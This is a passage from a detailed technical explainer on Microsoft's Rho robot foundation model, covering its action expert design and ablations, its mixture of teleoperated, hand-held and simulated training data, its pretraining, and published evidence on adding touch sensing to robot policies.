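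Their best scores came from specifying the angles of the robot's joints instead of the position of its gripper. Gripper positions worked better when a model had to learn from several kinds of robot or adapt to a new task, probably because "3 centimetres forward" means the same thing for any arm. Rho trains on more than a dozen kinds of robot, so its format fits this finding, but Bagaria and colleagues published no comparison of formats for Rho.

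Before training, the software scales the numbers so that most of them fall between −1 and 1. It scales each moment in the chunk separately, because a gripper is usually further from its starting point after a second than after a tenth of a second. With one scale for the whole chunk, the early movements would all be close to zero.

### How the action expert works

The name predates Rho. *π0* (2024), the paper on the forerunner of π0.5, used it for a set of 300 million parameters added to a vision-language model with 3 billion. Rho's version is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 12 blocks. It produces a chunk as follows:

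1. Phi-Phy processes the camera images and the instruction. The software takes the result after decoder block 14, and a small layer converts each token from 3,072 numbers to 2,048, the width of the action expert.
2. Another small layer turns the current position of the arms into one token. Each moment in the noisy chunk becomes a token too, so a chunk of 50 gives 51 tokens in all.
3. These tokens pass through the 12 blocks. Within each block, they first exchange information with one another, which allows the movements of the two arms to fit together. They then draw on Phi-Phy's tokens, for example for the location of the socket. Finally, each token goes through a further calculation on its own.
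4. The last layer outputs a velocity for every number in the chunk. The software subtracts a tenth of it and repeats steps 2 to 4 with the result, ten times in all.
5. The software removes the padding, reverses the scaling and passes the movements to the robot's controller.

Phi-Phy runs once per chunk, and all ten rounds use the same output. This is the main saving in the design, because only the action expert, which is much smaller, has to run ten times.

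The time t also determines how every block scales and shifts its numbers, because nearly pure noise needs a different correction from a nearly finished movement.

### Choosing the shape

Bagaria and colleagues chose this design by training several versions on 15% of their data, finetuning each one on RoboEval's eight tasks, and running each through 2,400 trials. They first varied the width, the number of blocks and the attention heads. Each block has several heads, which work in parallel to compare tokens with one another.

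| Width | Heads | Numbers per head | Blocks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 16 | 61.7 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 16 | 64.0 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 64.2 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 16 | 62.3 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 67.3 |

Heads with 128 numbers did best at both widths, and doubling the number of blocks added almost nothing. Bagaria and colleagues conclude that width also matters. The extra width seems to have helped only with more heads, because the wide version with 8 heads scored lower than the narrow version with 8.

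The smaller gaps in the table could be partly luck. With 2,400 trials, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. The team tested each version three times but did not report repeating the training, whose results can also vary by chance. The 5.6-point gap between the worst and best versions is more convincing than the 2.3-point gap between the first two rows.

The winning version had 1.649 billion parameters, about three times as many as the final one. The team then shrank it in three stages.

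| Version | Parameters | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the first test | 1,649 million | 67.3 |
| All blocks share one network for the time adjustments | 882 million | 67.3 |
| Groups of four heads share part of their calculations | 693 million | 67.2 |
| 12 blocks instead of 16 (the final design) | 542 million | 67.1 |

In the original design, each block had its own network for adjusting to the time t, and these networks took up nearly half of the parameters. In the final design, the blocks share one network, and each adds only a small correction of its own. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* credits an earlier model, FLOWER, with saving parameters in the same way.

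The versions scored too close together on LIBERO to tell which was better, so the team relied on RoboEval. The narrow baseline scored 97.3% on LIBERO, and the wide expert with shared time adjustments scored 97.8%.

### Reading one layer or many

All 12 blocks of Rho's action expert use the output of the same Phi-Phy layer. In π0 and π0.5, each block of the action expert reads the matching layer of the vision-language model, which could help if early layers hold more visual detail and later ones more of the meaning. Bagaria and colleagues built a version of Rho whose successive blocks read different layers of Phi-Phy. It succeeded 60.5% of the time on RoboEval, compared with 67.3% for the version with one shared layer.

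The gap of almost seven points is too large to attribute to chance in the trials, and it is the clearest result among the design tests. The higher-scoring design is also simpler and uses less memory. But the team offers no tested explanation for the gap and reports no scores for reading any single layer other than layer 14.

The result may also depend on the amount of data. Bagaria and colleagues discuss knowledge insulation, which limits how far training on movements can disturb what the vision-language model has already learned. It helped in a study that probably used more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings. In a smaller study of a model called MolmoAct2, reading layer by layer with insulation performed about the same as reading a single layer without it. The Rho team chose the simpler design partly because its dataset was closer in size to MolmoAct2's. A team with much more data could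 reasonably repeat the comparison.

### Why precise tasks gained most

The wide expert's gains came mainly on difficult tasks that involve contact and precision, including lifting a flat book from a table, stacking blocks and placing a book on a shelf. Bagaria and colleagues hypothesize that such tasks require more capacity. When a task is forgiving, many different movements succeed, so a rough prediction of the velocity is good enough. When a book has to go into a narrow gap, only a small range of movements succeeds, so the network must output clearly different velocities for almost identical inputs. They also suggest that heads with 128 numbers can preserve fine geometric detail, and that having 16 of them allows the network to relate many objects and points of contact at once.

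No experiment tested these mechanisms directly, and the team did not publish scores for each task and version. Hard tasks may have gained more because they had more room for improvement. The finished Rho lifts a tray in 99% of trials, so a better action expert could hardly raise that score. However, it closes the flaps of a box in only half of trials, and Bagaria and colleagues do not mention that task among those that gained. If their list is complete, room for improvement cannot be the whole explanation.

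## Gathering training data from robots, people and simulation

The action expert's 542 million parameters start out random, and it can learn to move a pair of arms only from recordings of movement. Unlike text and pictures, such recordings are scarce, because hardly anyone makes them except to train a robot. Each hour of teleoperated data takes at least an hour of an operator's time. Bagaria and colleagues say that an experienced operator generally completes a BusyBox task in less than 15 seconds, so the 1,993 demonstrations that Fortier and colleagues recorded come to only about eight hours of movement. Xiaomi (2026), a Chinese electronics company that released its own robot model in July, considers the scarcity of large, high-quality datasets the main limit on how far such models have grown.

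Microsoft Research described the same shortage in January and added that recordings including touch are especially rare. Gupta also noted in the announcement that teleoperation is impractical or impossible in many settings. Rho's training data therefore comes from several kinds of sources, and some of it involves no robot.

### What went into the mixture

Bagaria and colleagues call their pretraining data Rho-Tomyum. It is 90% robot movements, from more than a dozen kinds of robot, and 10% images with text.

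- Operators recorded teleoperated demonstrations on two-armed robots. These include private data for the three robots that Rho targets: the UR AI Trainer, the FR3 Duo and the YAM Box, a portable pair of arms common in research labs. The company Scale AI collected the UR AI Trainer recordings.
- People recorded other demonstrations with hand-held grippers, without a robot.
- Public datasets include a small part of Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled by many laboratories. This is the only part of the mixture with one-armed robots. The team left out seven of the collection's datasets, including DROID and BC-Z.
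- A smaller set of recordings comes from a simulated UR AI Trainer.
- The images and text come in equal parts from RoboPoint and RefSpatial, two of the datasets that had already helped to train Phi-Phy.

The team gave each data source a fixed weight that balanced its size against the need to cover different robots. If the team had drawn examples at random from the combined data, a robot with 1,000 hours of recordings would have appeared 20 times as often as one with 50, and the model would have learned little about the second. The team also scaled the movements separately for each dataset, so that a robot with a long reach would not dominate the loss.

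### Recording without a robot

The hand-held recordings follow a 2024 design called the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* explains that a person does the task with a hand-held gripper that has a camera attached. Software works out the gripper's path. The path and the pictures together give a model much the same material as a teleoperated demonstration.

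This removes the most expensive item from the process. *RDT2* (2026) describes a project that built about 100 such devices, with stronger materials and more precise tracking, and used them in more than 100 homes to collect over 10,000 hours of demonstrations. Xiaomi has since gathered more than 100,000 hours. *RDT2* also reports that a model trained this way could handle unfamiliar objects, scenes, instructions and robots at the same time.

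Rho can train on recordings from hand-held grippers because they contain the gripper's position, rotation and opening, which are the ten numbers Rho uses to describe each arm's movements. The recordings contain no joint angles, since a hand-held gripper has no robot joints. If the team had chosen joint angles, which gave the best scores in the tests by Feng and colleagues, it would first have had to calculate how a particular robot would follow each path. The hand-held devices also carried the standard YAM gripper, so the fingers in the pictures should look much the same as they do on a YAM Box.

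The main drawback is that a person's arm can make movements that a robot's cannot. Someone may twist a plug into a socket behind a monitor along a path that would exceed the robot's joint limits or make its two arms collide. The recording doesn't show this, so the model has to learn a robot's limits from other data.

### What to do with mistakes

A model that imitates a whole recording also learns the operator's mistakes, such as pushing a plug against the rim of a socket before getting it in on the second try. Bagaria and colleagues regard such errors as almost unavoidable in long, delicate tasks. The raw data for their three target robots came with labels marking the stretches that contained mistakes, and they removed those stretches. The public datasets in the mixture may still contain clumsy movements.

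Physical Intelligence has handled mistakes differently. It kept them in the first stage of training π0.5 and removed them from the later stage. For a newer model, π0.7, it kept them but labelled them as errors.

Recordings of mistakes can be useful for training because they often show the recovery too, and a robot will need to recover from its own mistakes. Cutting the mistakes, however, leaves clean demonstrations, which produce more fluent movements. Labelling the mistakes seems better in principle, since a model can then learn what to do after a missed insertion without learning to miss. This requires reliable labels, but the Rho team already had labels. Fortier and colleagues got some of the same benefit by recording demonstrations that began in awkward poses, which show a recovery without the mistake. The Rho team did not train a version with the mistakes left in, so it is unclear whether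 cutting them helped.

### Making demonstrations in simulation

Isaac Sim calculates how simulated arms and objects move and collide, and draws what the robot's cameras would see. It can run day and night without wearing out a robot, but something still has to control the simulated arms. A person could teleoperate them, but that would take as long as teleoperating real ones.

The Rho team used a method similar to OmniReset, which Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues at the University of Washington, Nvidia and Microsoft Research introduced in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Bagaria, Mullins and Kolobov worked on both projects. OmniReset needs no human demonstrations. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually does more of what earned high rewards.

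Reinforcement learning has trouble with a task like inserting a peg. An untrained controller waves the arm about more or less at random, so it practically never picks up the peg, turns it the right way and pushes it into the hole. It receives no reward for success and has nothing to learn from. Engineers usually help with demonstrations or a hand-designed series of easier lessons. OmniReset instead starts many of the attempts partway through the task:

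1. An engineer specifies which object to move, where it should end up, and the area in which the arm may work.
2. The software calculates 1,000 ways to grasp the object. It also places the object at its goal and knocks it loose with small random forces, which produces half-finished assemblies such as a peg partway out of its hole.
3. The software combines these into four kinds of starting state. The gripper may be away from the object, right next to it, holding it in the air, or touching it near the goal. The software discards states that are physically impossible.
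4. Many copies of the simulation run in parallel, each starting from a randomly chosen state. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses the results to improve the controller.
5. The trained controller performs the task over and over while the software records the movements and camera images.

The reward is the same for every task. The controller gets 1 when the object is close enough to its goal position and angle, and up to 0.1 for having the gripper near the object. It also gets a bonus for bringing the object closer to the goal:

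bonus = 0.1 × ½ × (e^(−position error/σ) + e^(−angle error/σ))

σ determines how quickly the bonus fades with distance. With no error, both exponentials equal 1 and the bonus is 0.1, so the reward for success is still ten times as large. The controller loses reward for large or jerky movements, and loses 100 for unsafe or physically invalid states.

Yin and colleagues observed that the controller learned the task backwards. Attempts that begin with the peg halfway in are the first to succeed, because even a clumsy push may finish the job. An attempt that begins with the peg in mid-air then only has to reach a state the controller can already handle, and the same process extends back to a peg lying on the table. Nobody specifies this order or the technique the controller uses. When inserting a drawer into a cabinet, it never learned to grasp the drawer, but flipped it over and pushed it in.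 To screw in a table leg, it pressed the leg against the table to get a better grip.

The team compared OmniReset with three methods that each received 100 successful demonstrations. Those methods made some progress when the object always started within the same 2-centimetre square, but struggled when it could start anywhere in an area of 40 by 30 centimetres. OmniReset succeeded consistently in the larger area. When the team ran fewer simulations in parallel, the controller learned to finish screwing in a leg that was already in place, but not to do the whole task.

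### From simulation to a real robot

This controller works from the exact positions of all the objects, information a real robot does not have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated runs with camera images and trained a second network to produce the same movements from the images.

Simulated images never look quite like real ones, so a network trained on a single simulated room might fail in a real one. The team therefore varied the scene's appearance, choosing from 920 lighting environments and 957 surface textures, and shifted the outside cameras by up to 5 centimetres and 2 degrees. It also varied masses, friction and motor delays. A network that has worked under all these conditions is more likely to work in a real room.

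The team also had to make the simulated arm move like the real one. They measured how the real joints responded to test movements and adjusted the simulated friction and delay to match. This cut the typical difference in joint angle between the two arms from about 7 degrees to under 2.

The table shows success rates as percentages. The real robot made 41 attempts with the peg, 55 with the table leg and 52 with the drawer.

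| | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions, simulated | 95.0 | 93.9 | 89.6 |
| Network with camera images, simulated | 55.5 | 43.7 | 84.0 |
| Network with camera images, real robot | 85.4 | 56.4 | 15.4 |
| The same, on the first try | 22.0 | 43.6 | 5.8 |
| Trained on 100 real demonstrations, real robot | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The results for the peg and the leg are good for a network whose robot training data came entirely from simulation. But the 85% success rate for the peg depends on generous rules. The robot could drop the peg and try again, and an attempt failed only if a person had to step in. If the arm got stuck, a separate program opened the gripper. The robot inserted the peg on the first try in only 9 of 41 attempts (22%). The ability to retry is useful, but the first-try rate would matter more to a factory that needs a part in place every ten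 seconds.

With the drawer, by contrast, the camera-based network did well in simulation but poorly on the real robot, where flipping the drawer magnified small errors in the arm's movements. It completed the task only about once every three minutes, even though the team had put a bracket behind the cabinet and layered mats to bring the drawer level with its opening.

The last row of the table compares 80,000 simulated runs with 100 real demonstrations, so it does not show that a simulated run is as useful as a real one. Simulation's advantage is that it can produce many runs quickly. Recording all 80,000 took about 24 hours on a single consumer-grade graphics card, after the controller had trained for between 8 and 24 hours on four larger ones. More runs also seemed to help, since going from 10,000 to 80,000 improved results on the real robot, although it hardly changed them in simulation.

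Yin and colleagues list several limits of OmniReset. It only handles tasks that move one rigid object to a goal, so it can't be used to fold laundry. It also depends on grasp-calculating software, which can fail to find varied grasps for objects with complicated, hollowed-out shapes. Because the simulated contact is slightly wrong, some tricks, such as turning a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, work only in the simulator. They also leave open whether the approach will extend to two arms, since stable two-handed grasps are harder to calculate in advance.

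### How much Rho relies on simulation

In January, Microsoft Research said simulation plays "a key role" in overcoming the data shortage. Rho-alpha trained on physical demonstrations, simulated tasks, and images with questions about them, and Rho trained on the same kinds of data. But simulation has a modest role in Rho's training mixture, covering one robot out of more than a dozen.

The proportions are clearer in the next stage of training, which fits Rho to a particular robot with about 300 hours of data. For the UR AI Trainer, Bagaria and colleagues used about 36 hours of successful simulated runs and 260 hours of real demonstrations, so roughly 12% of the data was simulated. They used no simulated data for the other two robots. The simulated runs covered five tasks: stacking cubes, placing objects with the left or right arm, and inserting objects with the left or right arm. The placement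 tasks used ten everyday objects in more than 80 combinations of starting point and destination.

At least four of these five tasks need only one arm. Simulation gave Rho extra practice at precise contact, while people supplied nearly all of its examples of two-handed work. This division makes sense given what OmniReset has been able to do so far, but it means simulation has not yet solved the shortage of training data for two-handed tasks, which Rho specialises in.

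None of this shows that Microsoft exaggerated in January. It argued for simulation partly because of the lack of recordings with touch, which Rho does not use, and it has not published how much of Rho-alpha's training data came from each source.

### The pretraining run

Bagaria and colleagues pretrained Rho on 48 Nvidia B200 AI processors. In each training update, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. On average, nine in ten updates used a batch of 3,072 robot examples and trained the whole model with flow matching. The others used 384 images with questions. They skipped the action expert and trained only Phi-Phy to predict the words or coordinates of the answer.

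The 10% share of image-and-text data therefore refers to updates. Because those batches are smaller, images with questions made up only about 1.4% of the training examples. The team also multiplied the loss on these examples by 0.02 to limit their effect on the parameters. They lightly but regularly reinforce what Phi-Phy already learned, while most of the training is about movement.

The team also used different learning rates for the two parts of the model. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. It was 0.0001 for the action expert, which starts from random numbers and has to change a great deal. The rate for Phi-Phy was a hundred times lower, at 0.000001, because large changes could destroy what it had already learned about plugs, sockets and sentences. Both rates rose gradually over the first 1,000 updates and fell to a tenth of their peak over the last 45,000.

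The team chose the action expert's rate of 0.0001 after pretraining four versions with different rates, finetuning each for 40,000 updates and testing it on RoboEval. The version with the chosen rate succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 64.1% at half that rate, 63.3% at double and 62.2% at five times the rate. The team did not test other rates for Phi-Phy.

During training, the software also changed the colours of the camera images at random, and slightly cropped and rotated the whole-scene view. This discourages the model from relying on particular lighting or an exact camera position. The software did not crop or rotate the wrist views, presumably because a wrist camera never shifts relative to its gripper.

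### What pretraining added

To test whether this data helped, Bagaria and colleagues finetuned three versions of Rho on the same simulated tasks. The first had no pretraining on movements, so it combined Phi-Phy with an untrained action expert. The second was pretrained on robot data alone, and the third on robot data with images and text. To save time, the team used 15% of the mixture. The table shows the success rates, in percent, after different amounts of finetuning.

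| Pretraining | LIBERO, 20,000 updates | RoboEval, 20,000 updates | RoboEval, 40,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 54.2 | 61.0 |
| Robot data | 94.3 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Robot data, images and text | 96.3 | 62.3 | 67.3 |

Pretraining on both kinds of data helped throughout. After 20,000 updates, the version pretrained on both did slightly better on RoboEval than the version without pretraining did after 40,000. This would halve the computing time for someone adapting the model.

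The images and text made up only 1.4% of the examples, but they added 6.5 points on RoboEval after 20,000 finetuning updates. After 40,000 updates, the gain was 2.1 points. Chance in the trials could explain the smaller gain but is unlikely to explain the larger one. The images and text seem to help Rho learn a new task faster, but may not make much difference to its final performance.

It is less clear why they help. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks, and the gains from images and text were uneven:

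| LIBERO group | Robot data | With images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (find the right bowl by its location) | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Object (pick out the named item) | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Goal (carry out different instructions in one scene) | 94.7 | 97.7 |
| Long (complete several stages) | 92.7 | 96.0 |

Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the images and text help most when a task depends on connecting the instruction to the scene over several stages. That fits the last two rows. But RoboPoint and RefSpatial mainly teach a model to find places and objects in a picture, so the spatial tasks should have benefited most. Those tasks also had the most room to improve, yet they gained only one point. A better explanation may be that the questions keep Phi-Phy from losing its understanding of language while it trains on movements, which would help with any varied or complicated instruction. The team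 cites other studies in which this kind of data had that protective effect.

More robot data probably helps as well. With the final action expert, Rho scored 67.1% on RoboEval after pretraining on 15% of the mixture and 73.4% after the full run. The full run also used batches three times as large, so the extra data may not account for all of the improvement.

The team tested the robot data only as a whole. They did not remove the hand-held recordings, the public datasets or the simulated runs one at a time, so we cannot tell which of them helped. A developer assembling a similar mixture on a small budget would have good reason to include some images and text, but would have to guess whether to spend the rest of the money on operators, hand-held grippers or simulation.

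## Adding touch

Rho learned to move from pictures, instructions and the positions of its arms. Touch sensors directly record what happens between the fingers and the object, which none of those inputs does. Several teams outside Microsoft have measured how much touch helps a robot, and on some tasks it helps a great deal. Microsoft has published no such measurement for Rho-alpha.

### What cameras miss

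When a gripper pushes a plug into a socket, the fingers and the body of the plug hide the prongs for the last few millimetres. If a prong catches on the rim, the camera image barely changes, because hard plastic looks the same under light and heavy pressure. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that two situations can look alike but need different movements because the contact or slip is different. In this example, the robot needs to push harder if the plug is halfway in, but back off and shift sideways if it is caught on the rim.

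Slip causes a related problem. When the prongs hit the rim, the plug may turn a few degrees between the fingers and point the wrong way. The arm's position readings don't show this, because the gripper is still where it should be. A sensor on the finger can detect the sideways drag as the plug turns.

Touch readings can also arrive before the next camera image. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *T-WLA* that the contact can change while the arms are still carrying out a chunk of actions, and that rerunning the whole vision model adds further delay.

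### The sensors

Touch sensors differ from one another much more than cameras do. In *FTP-1*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered recordings from 21 touch sensors and sorted the sensors by the form of their output. Seven produce images, five produce a grid of readings, and nine produce a short list of numbers. The best known of the image-producing sensors is GelSight, in which a small camera behind a soft pad films how the pad deforms.

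The grid sensors can be cheap and thin. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), Yang, Tangri and colleagues stuck one pad inside each finger of a gripper at the Toyota Research Institute. Each pad has a grid of 32 by 16 points whose electrical resistance changes with pressure, and the team recorded the resistance about 99 times a second. AnySkin, a magnetic skin described in *TacGELLO* (2026), is a layer of magnetised rubber over five magnetic sensors. Pressing or dragging the rubber changes the magnetic field, which each sensor measures in three directions, so each reading has 15 numbers.

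Many robots can already measure force at the wrist, but this is a different signal from touch. A wrist sensor typically gives six numbers: the push on the whole hand along three axes and the twist about each of them. It can detect that a socket is resisting the plug, but not how hard the fingers are squeezing, because the two fingers press in opposite directions and the forces cancel before they reach the wrist. It also doesn't directly show where on the finger the plug is touching. Yuan and colleagues' model has separate inputs for touch and force, with 15 slots for touch on different parts of the hand and six for forces at the wrist and fingers.

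Touch sensors also wear out, and they vary from one to the next. In the Toyota experiments, the resting values changed when the team replaced the pads. A replacement camera of the same type gives nearly the same picture, but a model trained with one touch pad may misread the signals from another.

### Where to put the signal

The simplest method is to treat touch as another picture. The Toyota team did this with a small model of 57 million parameters. They stretched each pad's grid to the size of a camera image and passed it through the same image network. This method worked well.

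The same idea has worked poorly in large pretrained models. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 touch forces as an additional input, and its average score on 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. Yuan and colleagues tested Tactile-VLA, which puts touch tokens into the vision-language part. It averaged 36% on their real robots, compared with about 45% for π0.5 without touch. A likely reason is that the vision-language model was not pretrained on such tokens, and learning to use them from a few dozen demonstrations disrupts its earlier training. The Toyota model did not have this problem with robot movements because it had not been trained on them before.

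A second approach feeds touch data to the part of the model that produces movements, not to the vision-language part. FTP-1 adds a tactile expert, a separate network of 300 million parameters, to π0.5. The action expert reads from both the tactile expert and the vision-language model. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a similar separation, in which touch and joint-torque readings have their own stream within the action network, which also learns to predict future readings.

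A separate network is not enough. When Yuan and colleagues added theirs to π0.5 without any pretraining on touch, the model averaged 42% on the real robots, still slightly worse than without touch. It did better only after training on about 3,000 hours of recordings with touch. Four months later, SimpleTouch avoided the need for such a large collection, using 50 demonstrations per task. It uses an existing touch encoder, unchanged, so the model only has to learn from the demonstrations how to use the encoder's output. SimpleTouch also trains the model to predict what the touch sensors will register a little later, much as the foresight term of Yu and colleagues trains a model to predict a future picture. Every demonstration contains a long series of touch readings, so this prediction gives the new network much more to learn from than the movements alone. Here too, the robot skips the prediction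 when it is working.

The remaining approach is to run touch in a fast loop that adjusts a slower plan. T-Rex and T-WLA both do this.

### How T-Rex works

T-Rex comes from a group at UC Berkeley, Nvidia and other institutions. It controls two arms with five-fingered hands, and its sensors measure the force on each finger and a map of how the fingertip has deformed. Like Rho, it uses flow matching and turns noise into a chunk of movements in ten steps. Its main idea is to divide those ten steps between two networks:

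1. The vision and language part processes the camera images and the instruction. It also predicts how the scene will look shortly, which gives the other parts some information about where things are heading.
2. The action expert starts from noise and takes the first six steps. This leaves an unfinished plan for 16 movements.
3. The tactile expert takes the last four steps, using the newest touch readings and the stored results from the vision part. The robot begins to move.
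4. After every four movements, the tactile expert returns to the same unfinished plan and completes it again with fresh readings. It does this four times per chunk, while the vision part runs only once.

In the earlier example for Rho, one number in a chunk goes from 1.0 to 0.4 in ten steps of 0.06. The first six steps set the rough course of the movement and bring the number to 0.64. The tactile expert then uses touch to settle the details in the remaining four. If the fingers register nothing unusual, it continues with the same velocity of 0.6, and the number ends at 0.64 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40. If a finger meets resistance, it might predict a velocity of 0.4, and the number would end at 0.48.

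Niu and colleagues found that performance dropped when the action expert took too few of the steps, because the plan was then too vague, and when it took too many, because touch could no longer change the plan much.

T-Rex also uses the last 16 force readings from each finger, because a single reading cannot show whether the pressure is rising or falling. A small network compresses these readings into codes from a learned list. One code might come to represent a sudden increase, for example. The tactile expert receives the codes along with the current force and the deformation map.

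Training took three stages. The vision part and the action expert first learned from 22,889 hours of video filmed from people's viewpoint, with no touch data. The whole model then trained on 100 hours of teleoperated recordings with touch, covering more than 200 objects and 22 basic kinds of movement. Finally, the team finetuned it on about 100 demonstrations of each task. Both experts learn to predict the same velocity, but the tactile expert is trained only on the last 40% of the path. The action expert is trained on the whole path, so it can still produce a complete movement by itself.

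On six of the tasks, the full model scored 65% on average, and a version without touch scored 42%. Touch raised the score on every task, by amounts ranging from 15 points for screwing in a light bulb to 36 points for pulling out a card. A version that used touch without the separate fast updates scored 60%, so most of the benefit came from having touch at all. With 16 trials per task, the remaining five-point difference could be due to chance. The scores include partial credit on tasks with several stages, so 65% is not the share of trials that the robot finished.

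T-WLA has a similar fast loop, but the loop edits a finished plan. A small network calculates a correction from recent touch data, and the software adds it to the movements the robot has not yet started. Each correction applies to the original plan, so corrections do not accumulate. Zhou and colleagues report 51% success on four tasks, compared with 23% for T-Rex. Both systems use touch, so these figures do not measure how much touch itself helps.

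### How much touch adds

The table compares success rates, in percent, with and without touch for the systems that published both.

| System | Tasks | Model without touch | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex | 6 real | The same design | 42 | 65 |
| FTP-1 | 6 simulated | π0.5 | 49.2 | 66.7 |
| FTP-1 | 6 simulated | π0.5 with the same additional robot training | 57.0 | 66.7 |
| SimpleTouch | 6 simulated | π0.5 | 46.3 | 77.5 |
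| SimpleTouch | 4 real | π0.5 | 37.5 | 71.3 |

The two FTP-1 rows show how easy it is to overstate the benefit of touch. FTP-1 beat the ordinary π0.5 by 17.5 points, but it also trained on many more robot recordings. When Yuan and colleagues gave π0.5 the same recordings without the touch data, it gained almost 8 points, so only the remaining 10 or so can count as evidence that touch helps.

Both teams tested π0.5 on the same six simulated tasks, but their results differ considerably. On placing a bottle, one team measured 16% and the other 31%, with 100 trials each. Small differences between papers therefore mean little. A gain of 30 points is harder to dismiss, but touch may not explain all of it, because SimpleTouch also has a network that π0.5 lacks.

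The Toyota experiment is the best controlled of the group. Yang and colleagues trained the same small model on the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, and varied only its sensor inputs. They ran 1,000 trials on a real arm. They kept the cameras overlooking the scene on throughout, and for three tasks they also tried removing the wrist camera.

| Task | Wrist camera | Without touch (%) | With touch (%) |
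|---|---|---|---|
| Place a rigid block | On | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Place a sponge without squashing it | On | 76.0 | 88.0 |
| Put a straw through a lid | On | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Insert a plug | On | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Insert a plug | Off | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | On | 50.0 | 71.7 |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | Off | 21.7 | 81.7 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | On | 46.7 | 65.0 |
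| Wipe a whiteboard | Off | 21.7 | 71.7 |

Touch did not help with the rigid block, which the cameras can see clearly and which can withstand a firm grip. It helped most when the fingers were out of sight or had to maintain steady pressure. It also made up for the missing wrist camera. The robot did better on all three tasks with touch alone than with the wrist camera alone, though the difference for the plug was small enough to be due to chance.

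The rows with the wrist camera on are the most relevant to adding touch to a robot like Rho's, which already has a camera on each wrist. In those rows, touch led to ten more successful plug insertions in 60 trials. If touch made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in sixteen. The experiment also used one arm, one type of sensor and a single training run for each version, so it is good evidence of where touch helps but weaker evidence of how much.

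### Simulated touch

Simulation is one way to make up for the shortage of recordings with touch. A simulator can already calculate where two objects meet. To simulate a touch pad, it must also calculate how far the object presses into the soft surface at each point and convert that depth into pressure. It converts movement along the surface into sideways drag. For a sensor like GelSight, it must then generate the image that the camera behind the pad would take.

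TacSL, a software library for simulating camera-based touch sensors, produces data of this kind. Bagaria and colleagues cite it and OmniReset as reasons to expect progress. The two would work well together because TacSL could simulate the touch signals at the fingers during OmniReset's insertions. The Rho report contains no experiment that combines them.

Real pads have uneven rubber and drifting sensors, which a simulator reproduces only roughly. Kolobov told TechTalks that Rho-alpha does not depend on a close match, and that simulated data is meant to give the model a "rough prior idea" of what touch and force signals look like and how they can be useful. For example, the model might learn from simulation that a sudden rise in force usually means the gripper has hit something, and learn the exact size of the rise from real recordings. This is a sensible aim, but Microsoft has not published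 a test of whether it worked.

Results from simulated touch tasks also need careful interpretation. Yuan and colleagues were surprised to find that π0.5 could lift a simulated bottle in 97% of trials without touch, so they reported a second average that left out the two lifting tasks. SimpleTouch inserted a simulated tube every time, but a real USB plug in only 6 of 20 attempts. The tasks are different, so the gap is not all due to the simulator, but a perfect score in simulation doesn't mean that a robot has mastered insertion.

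### Touch in Rho-alpha and in Rho

Some of the January videos show Rho-alpha controlling arms with touch sensors, but Microsoft Research did not name the sensors or show the same tasks without them. In the plug video, where touch ought to help most, a person had to step in. Microsoft's later product page lists touch among the model's key capabilities but gives no results for it.

The TechTalks article gives the fullest account of how Rho-alpha uses touch. It describes a "split architecture", but the phrase is the outlet's own, and neither the announcement nor the product page describes such a design. The central claim, that touch goes straight to the action expert, is still sound because the article quotes Kolobov directly. He also described the touch signal as the forces currently acting on the gripper's fingertips. Microsoft listed force as a sense it had yet to add, so the company probably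 meant force measured elsewhere, such as at the wrist.

Two other claims in the article are less reliable. The first is that touch cannot be represented as discrete tokens, but T-Rex does almost exactly that when it turns force readings into codes. The second is that the design lets the robot react instantly, but Kolobov described running all or part of the action expert faster on touch than on images as a long-term goal. So in January, Rho-alpha had touch in its action expert but probably not a fast loop like T-Rex's.

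The Rho models released in September have no touch input. Bagaria and colleagues discuss touch as future work and attribute the field's slow progress with it to sensors that lack a common standard, have technical shortcomings and are rare on working robots. They expect this to change as hands replace grippers on robots and as data collections like the one behind FTP-1 become available.

The list of contributions at the end of the report credits Tess Hellebrekers with setting up touch hardware on the UR AI Trainer and testing several ways of adding touch to Rho that "aren't described in this report". Microsoft's publications don't establish why the team left touch out. The experiments may have failed, as they did for others who added touch to a pretrained model in a simple way, or they may have been unfinished. The team may also have wanted the released models to run on robots without special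 fingers.

Hellebrekers has worked on touch with more success elsewhere. While at Meta, she helped develop a touch-sensing glove that both people and robots can wear. In *OSMO*, Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings of people wearing the glove, with no robot data. The robot succeeded in 72% of attempts at a wiping task, more than versions that used only vision. The Microsoft team therefore includes someone with relevant experience, but this result is not evidence about Rho-alpha. The team does not appear to have published any tactile results of its own since January.

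So a company that downloads Rho does not get the sense of touch that Microsoft advertised for Rho-alpha. It could try to add one, since the weights are open. Rho accepts up to 32 numbers for the state of the arms and probably uses 20 of them for two arms. That would leave 12, just enough for a six-number force reading from each wrist. A grid of several hundred touch points would need a new network. The model has never trained on either kind of signal, and the results with π0.5 suggest that a quick addition could easily make it worse.

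### Does a robot need touch?

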